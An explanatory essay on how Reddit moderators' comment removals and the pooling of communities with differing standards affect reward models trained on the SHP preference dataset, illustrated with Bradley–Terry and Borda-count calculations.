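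Weld and colleagues also found that members responded better to new moderators who took part in the community. When a new moderator had been active in the subreddit and in others before being appointed, and stayed active afterward, the share of comments about moderators that were positive rose by 2.5 percentage points. When none of these was true, it fell by half a point. Moderators who also post as ordinary members may better understand what other members value, or they may be more familiar and better liked.

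### Expert correction or a few people's judgment

The case for treating removals as expert correction is strongest on r/AskHistorians. Readers who ask about a subject usually can't tell a confident error from a sound answer, and collecting more of their votes doesn't fix that. Many of the forum's moderators are experts in some area of history, and they consult one another when they aren't sure about an answer. If they remove a popular myth, the remaining votes become a better guide to which answers are true, which helps a developer who wants a truthful chatbot.

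One opposing argument is that few people make these decisions. In April 2017, r/AskHistorians had 35 moderators and 593,788 subscribers. Another is that expertise justifies only some removals. When a moderator of r/ChangeMyView removes a reply for agreeing with the poster, the aim is to protect the forum's purpose, and the reply may be true and useful. The survey by Koshy and colleagues suggests that users would have kept many of the replies that moderators removed under this rule. In those cases, a developer who wants to know what people find helpful has lost evidence.

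Which argument applies depends on why moderators removed a comment, which SHP doesn't record. The r/AskHistorians data leaves out Holocaust denial, which is false, as well as an honest family story about ship's biscuit.

However, members of a strict forum chose to join it and can leave for a more relaxed one on the same subject, so they aren't a random sample of Reddit users. One reader told Gilbert that r/AskHistorians was more trustworthy than r/history, which has looser rules, and another said they would read r/AskHistorians less if its moderators relaxed the rules. On r/ChangeMyView, more active users supported the rules more, while users with more removals supported them less. Srinivasan and colleagues found that users whose comments moderators remove are also somewhat more likely to leave.

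Over time, this sorting should bring the voters closer to the moderators. Votes on r/AskHistorians then come largely from people who like long, careful answers and willingly accept the removals needed to get them. People who never joined, or who left, might vote differently.

The sorting is weakest in the most popular threads. When a question reaches r/all, people who have never seen the forum's rules can vote on the answers without joining. Gilbert found that subscriptions to r/AskHistorians jumped after such threads, so some of these visitors stayed, but even they could vote before learning the rules. Many of the votes for the highest-scoring answers may therefore come from people who hadn't chosen the forum's standards.

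## How removals change the set of comparisons

A removed answer can't enter a preference pair, whether or not voters would have agreed with the moderator, so removals leave fewer pairs. Because moderators remove some kinds of answer more than others, the remaining pairs also have less variety within them, and the surviving answers are an unrepresentative sample of what people wrote. The loss of pairs follows from arithmetic, and the loss of variety follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. The sampling problem is familiar in statistics, and recent papers have studied versions of it in shopping records and chatbot feedback.

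### Pairs disappear faster than answers

A thread with *n* answers contains at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, since each answer can be paired with *n* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Twenty answers give up to 190 pairs. If moderators remove sixteen of those answers, the remaining four give up to six pairs.

| Answers left out of 20 | Possible pairs | Share of the original 190 |
|---|---|---|
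| 20 | 190 | 100% |
| 16 | 120 | 63% |
| 10 | 45 | 24% |
| 4 | 6 | 3% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

Removing half of the answers in a long thread removes about three quarters of the pairs, because the number of pairs is roughly proportional to the square of the number of answers. SHP includes even fewer pairs because its timing rule discards those in which the earlier answer scored higher.

Removals discard less information than the pair counts in the table suggest. The 190 pairs come from 20 scores, so many of them follow from others. If the steam answer outscored the oven answer and the oven answer outscored the milk answer, we know how steam compares with milk. But training sums the loss function over pairs, so the 20-answer thread contributes about 32 times as many terms as the thread with four survivors.

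### How SHP's criteria interact with moderation

Removed comments fail several of SHP's criteria. *A Longitudinal Study of Italian and French Reddit Conversations* (2024) notes that its data list a removed comment's author as "[deleted]".

According to *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, a removal wipes every public detail of a comment except its ID. SHP excludes comments by deleted users, so this rule would catch removed comments like those in *A Longitudinal Study of Italian and French Reddit Conversations* even without a search for "[removed]".

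The same rule excludes good answers whose authors later closed their accounts. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) cites an estimate that around 25% of Reddit data has "[deleted]" as its author. Some of this content may be removals, but a dataset could also lose many answers that no moderator objected to because their authors' accounts were closed.

SHP also leaves out comments by moderators. This excludes notices about the rules, but it also excludes moderators' answers, and Gilbert found that moderators of r/AskHistorians do much of the answering themselves. If a moderator wrote one of a thread's four surviving answers, leaving it out cuts the possible pairs from six to three. In the thread about the photographs, moderators wrote both of the surviving top-level comments, so SHP could have used neither.

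Each comment also needs a score of at least 2. If readers had downvoted the skating anecdote to 1 or below, SHP would have excluded it just as if a moderator had removed it. Even the rejected answer in each pair is therefore one that readers liked on balance. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to tell liked answers from better-liked ones, but its training data includes few answers that moderators removed or readers voted down.

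The effect of removals also depends on which threads are chosen. Stanford's team started with the 1,000 top-scoring posts in each subreddit and used Reddit's search to find 25 similar posts for each, which gave up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. They kept only posts with a score of at least 10. Popular posts attract visitors who don't know the rules, so moderators may remove a larger share of the comments there. But these posts also attract more answers, so more may survive, and the number of pairs could be higher or lower than for less popular posts.

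The team collected no more than 50 comments per post, which narrows the gap in the number of pairs between strict and lenient forums. Suppose 200 answers survive on a popular question in a lenient forum and 10 survive in a strict one. Without the limit, the lenient thread could supply 19,900 pairs and the strict one 45, a ratio of about 442 to 1. With the limit, the lenient thread could supply 1,225 pairs, and the ratio falls to about 27 to 1. This assumes that removed comments didn't count toward the strict thread's limit of 50.

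### How many pairs each forum supplies

r/AskEngineers supplies 62,888 of SHP's pairs (16%) and r/AskCulinary 50,367 (13%), while r/AskHistorians supplies 3,541 (0.9%). For every pair from r/AskHistorians, there are about 18 from r/AskEngineers.

Strict moderation probably explains part of this gap, but the counts alone can't show how much. Few people can write a careful answer about medieval taxation, so r/AskHistorians might have few answers per question even without removals. r/AskCarGuys has 3,503 pairs, slightly fewer than r/AskHistorians, and strict scholarly standards are unlikely to be the reason. r/ChangeMyView has 41,646 despite its strict rule for direct replies. A forum's traffic, its members' habits and the exclusion of moderators' answers all affect the total.

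SHP lists the post each pair came from, so anyone can check whether a forum has few threads or few pairs per thread. Heavy removal should produce few pairs per thread, but so should a shortage of people able to answer. To tell these two causes apart, a researcher would need to know how many top-level comments users posted in those threads and how many of those comments the moderators removed.

### A standard that cancels out

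Removals also determine which qualities a reward model can learn about. Suppose an answer's reward has one part for citing sources and another for everything else:

$$r(x,A) = \beta s_A + q(x,A)$$

Here *s*<sub>A</sub> is 1 if answer A cites sources and 0 if it doesn't, β is the value of citing them, and *q* covers the answer's other qualities. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta(s_A - s_B) + q(x,A) - q(x,B)\big)$$

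If both answers cite sources, *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> is 0 and β drops out. The predicted probability is the same whether β is 5, 0 or −5. Training can't adjust β either, because the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \beta} = -\sigma\big(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{preferred}}\big)\,(s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{rejected}}) = 0$$

If moderators removed every unsourced answer, their forum's votes would provide no information about how much its members value sources, even if they cared about sourcing more than the members of any other forum. In pooled training, β would be estimated entirely from forums where sourced and unsourced answers remain side by side.

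This is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) make a similar point in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They note that a part of the reward that depends only on the question, and is added to the rest, has no effect on which answer wins. Under perfect enforcement, sourcing works the same way, since knowing which forum a question came from is enough to know that its answers cite sources. To learn the effect of each feature reliably, they also assume that every combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data. A forum with no unsourced answers violates this condition, which they call latent positivity.

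They also tested what happens when two features usually appear together. Using UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, they created preference labels with a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They trained reward models on sets in which the two ratings were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on pairs in which the correlation was negative. Accuracy was 64.5% for the model trained without correlation and 57.8% for the one trained with a correlation of 0.9.

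On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. A developer who tested a reward model only on other surviving answers from the same forums might therefore miss the problem. SHP's own test set consists of such answers.

Enforcement is incomplete in practice, so β rarely cancels completely. According to Gilbert, r/AskHistorians requires sources only if someone asks for them, though many people include them anyway. Moderators also miss violations, as Park and colleagues found for Reddit-wide norms.

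If a share *p* of surviving answers cite sources and answers are paired at random, a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs contain one sourced and one unsourced answer. A model can learn about β only from these mixed pairs. The table applies this formula to the 3,541 pairs from r/AskHistorians, using invented values of *p*.

| Surviving answers that cite sources | Mixed pairs | Number in r/AskHistorians |
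|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about 1,770 |
| 90% | 18% | about 640 |
| 95% | 9.5% | about 340 |
| 99% | 2% | about 70 |

If a developer trained a model on r/AskHistorians alone, a few hundred mixed pairs could reveal a strong preference for sources. That preference would be harder to detect in pooled training. If only 5% of answers on r/AskCulinary cited anything, 9.5% of its pairs, or about 4,800, would be mixed. The pooled value of β would then depend far more on votes from r/AskCulinary than on votes from r/AskHistorians.

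### Why surviving votes can mislead

The unsourced answers that survive in a strict forum may also be unusually good, since moderators had a reason to make an exception for them. Suppose answer quality is spread evenly from 1 to 10. Moderators keep sourced answers with a quality of 4 or higher, but unsourced ones only at 8 or higher. Voters score each answer by its quality, plus one point if it has sources.

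The surviving sourced answers then have an average quality of 7 and an average appeal of 8, while the unsourced ones average 9 on both. Unsourced answers therefore look more popular, even though voters like sources. A reward model that measured quality perfectly would compare equally good answers and find the true effect of sources. A model that measured quality less accurately would attribute some of the effect of higher quality to the lack of sources. The apparent taste for humor on r/AskScience may have a similar cause.

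Removals create selection bias because moderators remove comments for their content, which also affects votes. If a server fault erased one comment in five at random, the rest would be a smaller but fair sample. Statisticians describe data as missing not at random when the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data.

Collecting more votes on the remaining answers doesn't show how readers would have ranked the removed ones. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways. If moderators remove two, votes can show only how readers rank the other two, which leaves 12 possible rankings of all four. In those 12, either removed answer could be anywhere from first to last.

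The same uncertainty affects conclusions about style. If the longer answer won all six of the remaining pairs in the 20-answer thread, the longer answer could have won anywhere from 3% to 100% of the original 190 pairs. A reward model will still score answers like the removed ones, but this forum's votes provide no direct check on those scores.

### Removed comments as rejected answers

The most direct way to restore the contrast between sourced and unsourced answers is to recover removed comments from an archive and use them as rejected answers. This substitutes a moderator's decision for the missing votes, so it assumes that voters would have ranked the removed answer lower. The survey of r/ChangeMyView users suggests that this assumption is often wrong there. A developer who wants to reproduce the moderators' standard doesn't need the assumption, but the new labels wouldn't record what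 voters preferred.

Labels made from removals could easily outnumber those made from votes. In the 20-answer thread, pairing each of the 4 surviving answers with each of the 16 removed ones gives 64 pairs, compared with 6 pairs of surviving answers. The other 120 possible pairs each contain two removed answers, and nothing shows which is better.

Experiments with other kinds of feedback show that treating missing approval as disapproval can make a reward model less accurate. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated users who copied a chatbot's answer only if they liked it and were also inclined to copy. A reward model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in users' true preferences on three datasets. The team's method, which estimated separately whether users liked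 an answer and whether they were inclined to copy it, explained 31%, 52% and 79%.

Removal is stronger evidence against an answer than a user's failure to copy it. Still, neither a missing vote total nor a missing copy shows that people disliked the answer.

Many removed comments, like the hundreds of complaints in the thread about the photographs, aren't answers. Pairing these with a real answer would mostly teach a model that a complaint doesn't answer a question. A developer would need to know why moderators removed each comment, but *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, which released more than two million removed comments, had no record of the reasons. To form a pair, the developer would also need to know which question each comment answered.

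Using removed comments is also ethically controversial. The researchers behind that release acknowledged this and discussed it with their ethics board. They decided that learning how communities govern themselves justified the risks if they took precautions, so they left out comments that users had deleted themselves and didn't link the removed comments to their authors.

That justification is weaker for a commercial chatbot. The commenters never agreed to this use, and a company would receive much of the benefit. Moderators may also have removed a comment to protect someone, as with the jokes about the women in the photographs. Even if the model learns to avoid these comments, the company would still have to store and copy them. Asking a forum's moderators for permission, as Gilbert did, would address part of the objection but wouldn't give the commenters a say.

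A developer who lacks the removed text could edit surviving answers instead, for example by deleting the sources from a good history answer and using the shortened version as the rejected one. The two versions would differ in sourcing and little else, so β would no longer cancel. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a modest gain from training on counterfactual examples to correct other biases, such as a preference for vague or jargon-filled answers. Average miscalibration, which measures how far the models' preferences departed from people's, fell by 6.9%. With edited history answers, though, the label would come from the developer's reading of the forum's rules rather than from a vote.

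### Weighting pairs by their chance of survival

Another repair, called inverse probability weighting, keeps only the surviving pairs but gives more weight to those that were unlikely to survive. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) apply it to purchases from an online wine shop in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*. Shoppers can compare only the wines they come across, so popular wines appear in too many comparisons. The researchers estimate each wine's chance of being seen, then weight each pair by 1 divided by the product of its two wines' chances.

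For moderation, the method would use each answer's chance of surviving removal. If anecdotes have a 10% chance and explanations have an 80% chance, a pair with one of each has an 8% chance of both surviving and gets a weight of 12.5. A pair of explanations has a 64% chance and gets a weight of about 1.6. The larger weight lets the few surviving anecdotes represent the many that moderators removed.

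This weighting works only if the surviving anecdotes appeal to voters about as much as the removed ones would have. If moderators leave up the best anecdotes, the weights make voters seem fonder of anecdotes than they are. Each kind of answer also needs some chance of surviving, because weights can't be applied to pairs that aren't in the data.

Multiplying the two chances is correct only if answers survive independently. A moderator might remove every anecdote in one thread while nobody checks another. Two anecdotes in the same thread would then both survive more often than the 1% that multiplication gives.

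The chance that a comment will be removed is hard to estimate. Kim and colleagues trained a separate model on each subreddit's past removals, and the models had an average AUC of 0.90. Given one removed and one surviving comment, a model would typically give the removed one a higher predicted chance of removal about 90% of the time. But they trained the models on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, so the models overestimate the chance of removal in ordinary use.

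Suppose such a model gives a comment a 90% chance of removal in a forum that actually removes 2% of comments. Multiplying the odds of 9 to 1 by 2/98 gives a removal chance of about 16%. The comment's survival chance is therefore about 84%, not 10%, and its weight should be about 1.2 instead of 10. Weighting can also work poorly when a model predicts removals almost perfectly, because some kinds of answer then have almost no chance of surviving, leaving few examples to weight.

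Weighting gave mixed results in a related use. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of users who copy answers, a standard version of weighting explained 6% of users' preferences on one dataset, against 12% with no correction. It did about as well as no correction on another dataset and slightly better on the third (59% against 55%). They attribute the weak results partly to treating uncopied answers as disliked, which a method limited to surviving pairs would not do.

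Weighting doesn't entirely avoid the ethical objection either. To estimate from the text how likely a comment is to survive moderation, a developer needs examples of removed comments, even if the reward model is never trained on them.

### Caps, quotas and learning from what stays up

Caps and quotas control the number of pairs without requiring the removed text. Stanford's team suggests limiting the pairs from each post to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning a general pattern. With a cap of five, the thread with 20 answers and the thread with four remaining answers could each contribute five pairs, instead of 190 and six. A thread with one remaining answer would still contribute none.

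A quota can give every subreddit the same number of pairs. The smallest subreddit in SHP, r/AskSocialScience, has 3,041 pairs, so taking that many from each of the 18 would discard about 86% of the dataset. A developer could instead keep every pair and weight each subreddit equally. Each pair from r/AskHistorians would count about six times, and each pair from r/AskEngineers about a third of a time. Heavier weights on a small set of answers make overfitting more likely.

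Weighting forums equally is also a value judgment that each forum's standards deserve equal influence. A developer building a cooking assistant would have little reason to accept it. A quota also cannot recover a standard that has canceled out, because multiplying a slope of zero by six still gives zero.

Surviving answers may still contain evidence of that standard, even if comparisons between them don't. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) uses the answers a community accepts as a guide to what it prefers. The method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds 150 earlier questions similar to the new one, and rates a candidate answer higher if it closely resembles many of the answers to those questions. If nearly all history answers cite sources, an unsourced one might have few close matches and get a lower rating, so the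 method could detect a norm that pairwise votes don't reveal.

They tested the method on SHP without using its preference labels. On r/AskHistorians, it picked the higher-scoring answer 72% of the time, compared with 74% for the larger SteamSHP model, which was trained on the labels. SHP's test set has only 164 pairs from that forum, so the two-point difference could be due to chance. The gap was wider on r/AskCulinary, where the method reached 57% and SteamSHP 72%, and on r/AskSocialScience, where they reached 64% and 80%.

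The strong result on r/AskHistorians fits the idea that strict forums leave a clear pattern in what stays up. But every test pair contained two surviving answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would rate removed answers lower. Gerard and Volkova warn against treating acceptance as endorsement, because moderation and unequal participation affect which answers remain. A model trained this way could learn to avoid stories like the family one about ship's biscuit because moderators had removed them, even if r/AskHistorians readers would have enjoyed them.

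## What a single reward function learns from communities that disagree

In pooled training, a reward model is given a question and an answer but not the subreddit they came from. If two communities rank the same kinds of answer differently, the model has to use one set of rewards for both. Which community's preferences those rewards match better depends partly on how many pairs each community supplies, and removals can sharply reduce that number in a strict subreddit.

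### Two forums and one pair of answers

Lifehacker illustrated r/ExplainLikeImFive with a user's question about what happened during the Troubles, a conflict in Northern Ireland that lasted from the late 1960s to 1998. Those events are also old enough for r/AskHistorians, which doesn't allow questions about the last 20 years. But r/AskHistorians tells readers in its sidebar to upvote well-sourced answers, while r/ExplainLikeImFive asks for simplified ones in its own.

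Suppose questions like this one attract two kinds of answer on both forums. One kind cites sources throughout, and the other gives the same account in plain language without sources. When neither is removed, the sourced answer scores higher in 90% of pairs on r/AskHistorians but only 30% on r/ExplainLikeImFive. These percentages are invented.

Let *p* be the share of pairs in which the sourced answer scores higher, and let *d* be its reward minus the plain answer's reward. The average Bradley–Terry loss and its slope are

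$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dd} = \sigma(d) - p$$

The loss is smallest when *d* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where its slope is zero. A model trained only on r/AskHistorians would learn a difference of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ +2.20, and a model trained only on r/ExplainLikeImFive would learn ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85.

A pooled model fits the average of the two percentages, weighted by each forum's share of the pairs. If r/AskHistorians supplies a share *w* of the pairs, that average is *p* = 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.6*w*.

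| Share of pairs from r/AskHistorians | Sourced answer scores higher | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | +2.20 |
| 50% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 36% | −0.58 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |

The sign changes at a share of one third. Readers' preferences are the same in every row, so the number of pairs alone determines which answer the model scores higher.

r/AskHistorians supplies 14% of the pairs that SHP takes from these two forums. With that share, the plain answer would win, and r/AskHistorians would need about three times as many pairs to change the result. The share is a by-product of traffic, the collection rules and removals, and nobody chose it as the proper weight for the judgment of r/AskHistorians readers.

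Removals alone can cause the flip. Suppose each forum starts with 1,000 pairs that compare a sourced answer with a plain one. If moderators of r/AskHistorians then remove enough plain answers to leave 250 of their forum's pairs, its share of the pooled data falls from 50% to 20%, and the reward difference falls from +0.41 to −0.32. The pooled model now prefers plain answers because the moderators enforced their preference for sources more strictly.

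A test of overall accuracy could easily miss this. When r/AskHistorians supplies 10% of the pairs, the pooled model always picks the plain answer and is right in 64% of all pairs, compared with 72% for two separate models. But on r/AskHistorians it is right in only 10% of pairs, while a separate model would be right in 90%. The Stanford team reports that a single model trained on all of SHP scores 72% to 73% overall, but from 65% to 80% on individual subreddits.

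A small difference in reward can also become a large difference in a chatbot's behavior. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of RLHF, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*<sup>*kr*</sup>, where *r* is the reward and *k* sets how heavily training weights it. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to write either answer and *k* is 5. The sourced answer's reward is 0.58 lower, so the plain answer becomes about 18 times as likely. The chatbot would then write the sourced answer only about 5% of the time, even though it scored higher in 36% of the pairs.

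### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's income, mood or instructions. In pooled training, the subreddit is hidden context, although SHP records it for every pair and a developer could add it to the input.

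Their main result covers any number of answers. It states that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer. For *n* answers,

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

where *P*(*a* ≻ *b*) is the share of all comparisons between *a* and *b*, from every community, that *a* wins.

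Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, the slope for each answer's reward is zero, which means that

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = B(a)$$

The left side is the answer's average win rate as the model predicts it, and the right side is its actual average win rate. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

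Suppose the question about the Troubles receives four answers: an essay with sources, a clear summary that names one book, an analogy about neighbors fighting over a house, and a bare timeline. The two forums rank them as follows:

- r/AskHistorians: essay, summary, timeline, analogy
- r/ExplainLikeImFive: analogy, summary, timeline, essay

The table shows each answer's Borda count for three different shares of the comparisons.

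| Answer | r/ExplainLikeImFive supplies 50% | 60% | 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Analogy | 50% | 60% | 86% |
| Essay | 50% | 40% | 14% |
| Timeline | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When each forum supplies half of the comparisons, the pooled model ranks the summary first, though neither forum would. It scores the essay and the analogy equally, though both forums see a large difference between them. The summary still ranks first when r/ExplainLikeImFive supplies 60% of the comparisons, even though 60% of them favor the analogy over the summary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda-style rules, which can favor a widely accepted second choice over what a strong majority wants.

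The last column uses each forum's actual share of their combined pairs in SHP. With these shares, the pooled ranking is identical to r/ExplainLikeImFive's, with the essay last.

The summary may be a reasonable compromise for a chatbot that doesn't know who is asking, since both forums rank it second. But a ranking doesn't show how much less readers like their second choice than their first. The Borda count would be the same whether readers of both forums liked the summary almost as much as their favorite or found it barely adequate.

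To illustrate the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises college applicants. It asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority gain a little, while the students who need the grant lose a lot. The researchers prove that no method can always determine from comparisons alone which answer has the higher average benefit, even with unlimited data. SHP's labels have the same limitation, because they would look the same whether r/AskHistorians readers slightly preferred sourced answers or thought unsourced ones worthless.

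The Borda count also depends on which other answers are present, so removing one answer can change how the rest compare. If moderators on both forums removed the timeline and the forums had equal shares, the summary, essay and analogy would tie at 50%. The summary led only because both forums ranked it above the timeline, while each forum ranked the other's favorite below the timeline. If only r/AskHistorians moderators acted, and they removed the analogy, its remaining comparisons would all come from r/ExplainLikeImFive, where it wins every time. The pooled model would then rank the analogy first, even if the forums had equal shares.

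Adding answers can also change the result. Suppose two more people write weaker versions of the analogy, and both forums rank these just below the original. With equal shares, the original's Borda count rises from 50% to 70%, and the summary's falls to 60%. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone has to decide how similar the answers must be for it to apply.

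Another correction changes the weights in the loss. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that suitable weights can make the rewards follow majority preferences. This would stop the summary from beating an answer that most comparisons favor. It wouldn't help r/AskHistorians, because the majority in the pooled comparisons would still come mostly from r/ExplainLikeImFive pairs.

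The Borda result assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the model can give each answer its own reward. SHP's timing rule alone breaks the second assumption, so the Borda count indicates the direction in which pooling shifts the rewards, not their exact order.

### When the question reveals the community

So far, the two forums have shared a question, but most questions in SHP suggest which forum they came from. Someone asking how to separate raspberries into seeds is almost certainly on a cooking forum, and someone asking how a lightsaber cuts through a door is probably on r/AskScienceFiction. Mixing these forums in one dataset is mostly harmless because a reward model takes the question as input, so it can learn to reward practical tips for raspberries and consistency with the films for lightsabers.

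The calculation for the Troubles can include this. Let *q*(*x*) be the chance that a question worded like *x* came from r/AskHistorians instead of r/ExplainLikeImFive, judging by the training pairs. The best prediction for the sourced answer is then

$$P(\text{sourced} \succ \text{plain} \mid x) = 0.3 + 0.6\,q(x)$$

A forum's influence on the learned reward therefore depends on its share of pairs on questions that the model can't tell apart, which may be very different from its share of the whole dataset. If r/AskHistorians supplies 10% of all pairs but 90% of those about medieval taxation, the model can learn a reward difference of +1.66 on that subject, close to the forum's own +2.20. On a question that both forums receive equally often, the model learns +0.41.

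A single reward model can learn each community's standards only if it has enough capacity to keep them separate. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a restricted reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on the right one. For example, a model might be able to judge answers only by length. Everyone may prefer a 300-word summary to the same summary with 50 words of padding, but if longer answers win most other comparisons, the model will reward the padding.

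Real reward models use much more than length, and larger ones seem to lose less from pooling. In *VASTU*, which predicts whether comments in 15 subreddits were highly upvoted, pooling lowered the AUC of a simple statistical model from 0.69 to 0.65. It lowered the AUC of ModernBERT, a much more capable language model, only from 0.74 to 0.73.

A larger reward model doesn't help when a question's wording doesn't indicate which community it came from. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) point out that r/AskHistorians and r/History receive similar questions but have different rules. They also tested whether a community label helps less when the question already indicates the community.

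On r/ExplainLikeImFive, the title of the question about the Troubles would begin with "ELI5", and a reward model could learn to favor simple answers to questions with this marker. Without the marker, the question could have come from either forum, and the model would have to average their standards.

Most people who ask a chatbot about the Troubles won't type "ELI5". A reward model that relies on that marker may therefore predict Reddit votes well on both forums but still predict poorly what a chatbot user wants. If most of the unmarked history questions in its training data came from r/AskHistorians, it could score an essay above the two paragraphs the user wanted.

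An answer's style can also indicate which subreddit it came from. A long essay with sources looks like r/AskHistorians, so a model could learn to score essays on thoroughness and analogies on simplicity. But no pair in SHP compares an essay from one subreddit with an analogy from another. When a chatbot writes one answer in each style, the reward model still has to rank them, and SHP has no votes that can be used to check that ranking.

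### Two meanings of "incompatible"

When two communities rank the same answers in opposite orders, as the two forums do with the essay and the analogy, their standards are incompatible and a reward model gets contradictory labels. People also call standards incompatible when one community demands more than the other, but that difference doesn't produce contradictory labels.

Suppose every answer has a quality from 1 to 10, and readers of two forums prefer better answers. Moderators of the strict forum remove everything below 7, and moderators of the lenient one remove everything below 3. The moderators would disagree about whether to remove an answer of quality 5, but the votes never conflict, because the better answer wins every pair on both forums.

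Pooling is useful here because the lenient forum supplies pairs that compare a 4 with a 6, which the strict forum lacks. But the pooled model can't learn the strict forum's minimum quality, because Bradley–Terry rewards show only which of two answers is better, not whether either is good enough. If a chatbot writes answers of quality 2, 3, 4 and 5, best-of-N sampling will return the 5, which the strict forum's moderators would have removed. To learn the minimum, a developer would need records of removals or some other judgment of single answers.

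Removals can make communities with opposite rankings look as if they differ only in their minimum standards. If moderators of r/AskScience remove every anecdote, its votes can't contradict those of a forum that favors anecdotes. In the earlier formula, the strict forum's share *w* would be zero, and the pooled model would learn the other forum's preference without any sign of conflict.

Some of the disagreement between communities is still measurable after moderators remove comments. *VASTU* estimates how much different traits raise or lower a comment's predicted approval. First-person words such as "I" raised it in a group of advice forums that includes r/LegalAdvice, but lowered it in a group of science forums that includes r/AskScience and a group of question forums that includes r/AskHistorians. Supportive and polite language also raised it in the advice forums and lowered it in the science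 forums. *PrefPalette* (2025), which studied 45 subreddits, found that scholarly communities favored longer answers, support communities favored empathy, and communities built around conflict favored sarcasm and directness.

These are differences in average taste, not opposite votes on the same two answers. Some probably do little harm when the communities' data is pooled for training, because questions about landlords rarely resemble questions about black holes. The *VASTU* groups are also broad. The one with r/AskHistorians includes r/AskWomen and r/IAmA, so its average may not reflect what readers of history answers like.

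### What pooling gains and what it costs

The practical argument for pooling is that small forums have too little data. How much this matters depends on how far the forums disagree. If a developer had only 25 pairs from r/AskHistorians comparing a sourced answer with a plain one, an estimate from those pairs alone would typically miss the true figure of 90% by about 6 percentage points. A pooled model with 10% of its data from r/AskHistorians would predict 36% and miss by 54 points, and adding more data in the same proportions wouldn't reduce that error.

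If the true figures were 60% on r/AskHistorians and 55% on the other forum, pooling would be better. The estimate from 25 pairs would typically be off by about 10 points, while one from a large pooled dataset would be off by less than 5. One dataset can contain both situations, so pooling may improve a model's judgment of clarity but worsen its judgment of sourcing.

Another argument is that communities share many ideas about quality. Readability helped posts across the 100 subreddits that Goyal and colleagues studied, and *VASTU* found that it generally helped comments too. Training data from many forums also covers more subjects and writing styles than data from any one forum.

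The strongest evidence that communities share standards comes from *WorldPM*, a study of forum votes by Wang and colleagues. They trained one model on StackExchange votes in general and another on pairs from its mathematics board alone. The mathematics model matched the general one at predicting chatbot users' choices (62.9% against 62.8%) and beat it on RM-Bench (75.0% against 72.5%). Votes on mathematics answers evidently carry information about good answers to many other questions.

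This result supports training a model on one community's votes and applying what it learns elsewhere, but it gives weaker support for mixing communities. The model trained on pairs from all of StackExchange did no better on these two tests, even though those pairs covered many more subjects.

Stanford's team found less transfer on Reddit. They warn that a model trained on one subreddit, such as r/AskCulinary, will do poorly on an unrelated one, such as r/AskCarGuys. The findings probably differ partly because the tests do. Many of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks test whether a model can pick the correct answer, and correctness means much the same everywhere. Predicting votes on a car forum also requires knowing what its members like. As Wang and colleagues added StackExchange pairs, their models kept improving at spotting flawed answers, and the larger ones improved on questions with definite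 answers, but the models did not improve steadily on tests of subjective preference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF to measure how mixing two standards affects a reward model. Annotators for that dataset judged some pairs of replies by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness pairs picked the more helpful reply 72.6% of the time. Adding the harmlessness pairs, without labeling which standard applied, lowered this to 68.2%.

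The mixture also had a benefit. The researchers tested the models on replies to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model rated the harmful reply above a safe one 52.4% of the time, the mixed model 25.1%, and a model trained only on harmlessness 3.7%. The mixed model therefore did worse on each standard than the model trained for that standard, much as the pooled ranking of the four answers gave neither forum its first choice. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict more sharply than the standards of two question forums, so the loss in SHP may be smaller.

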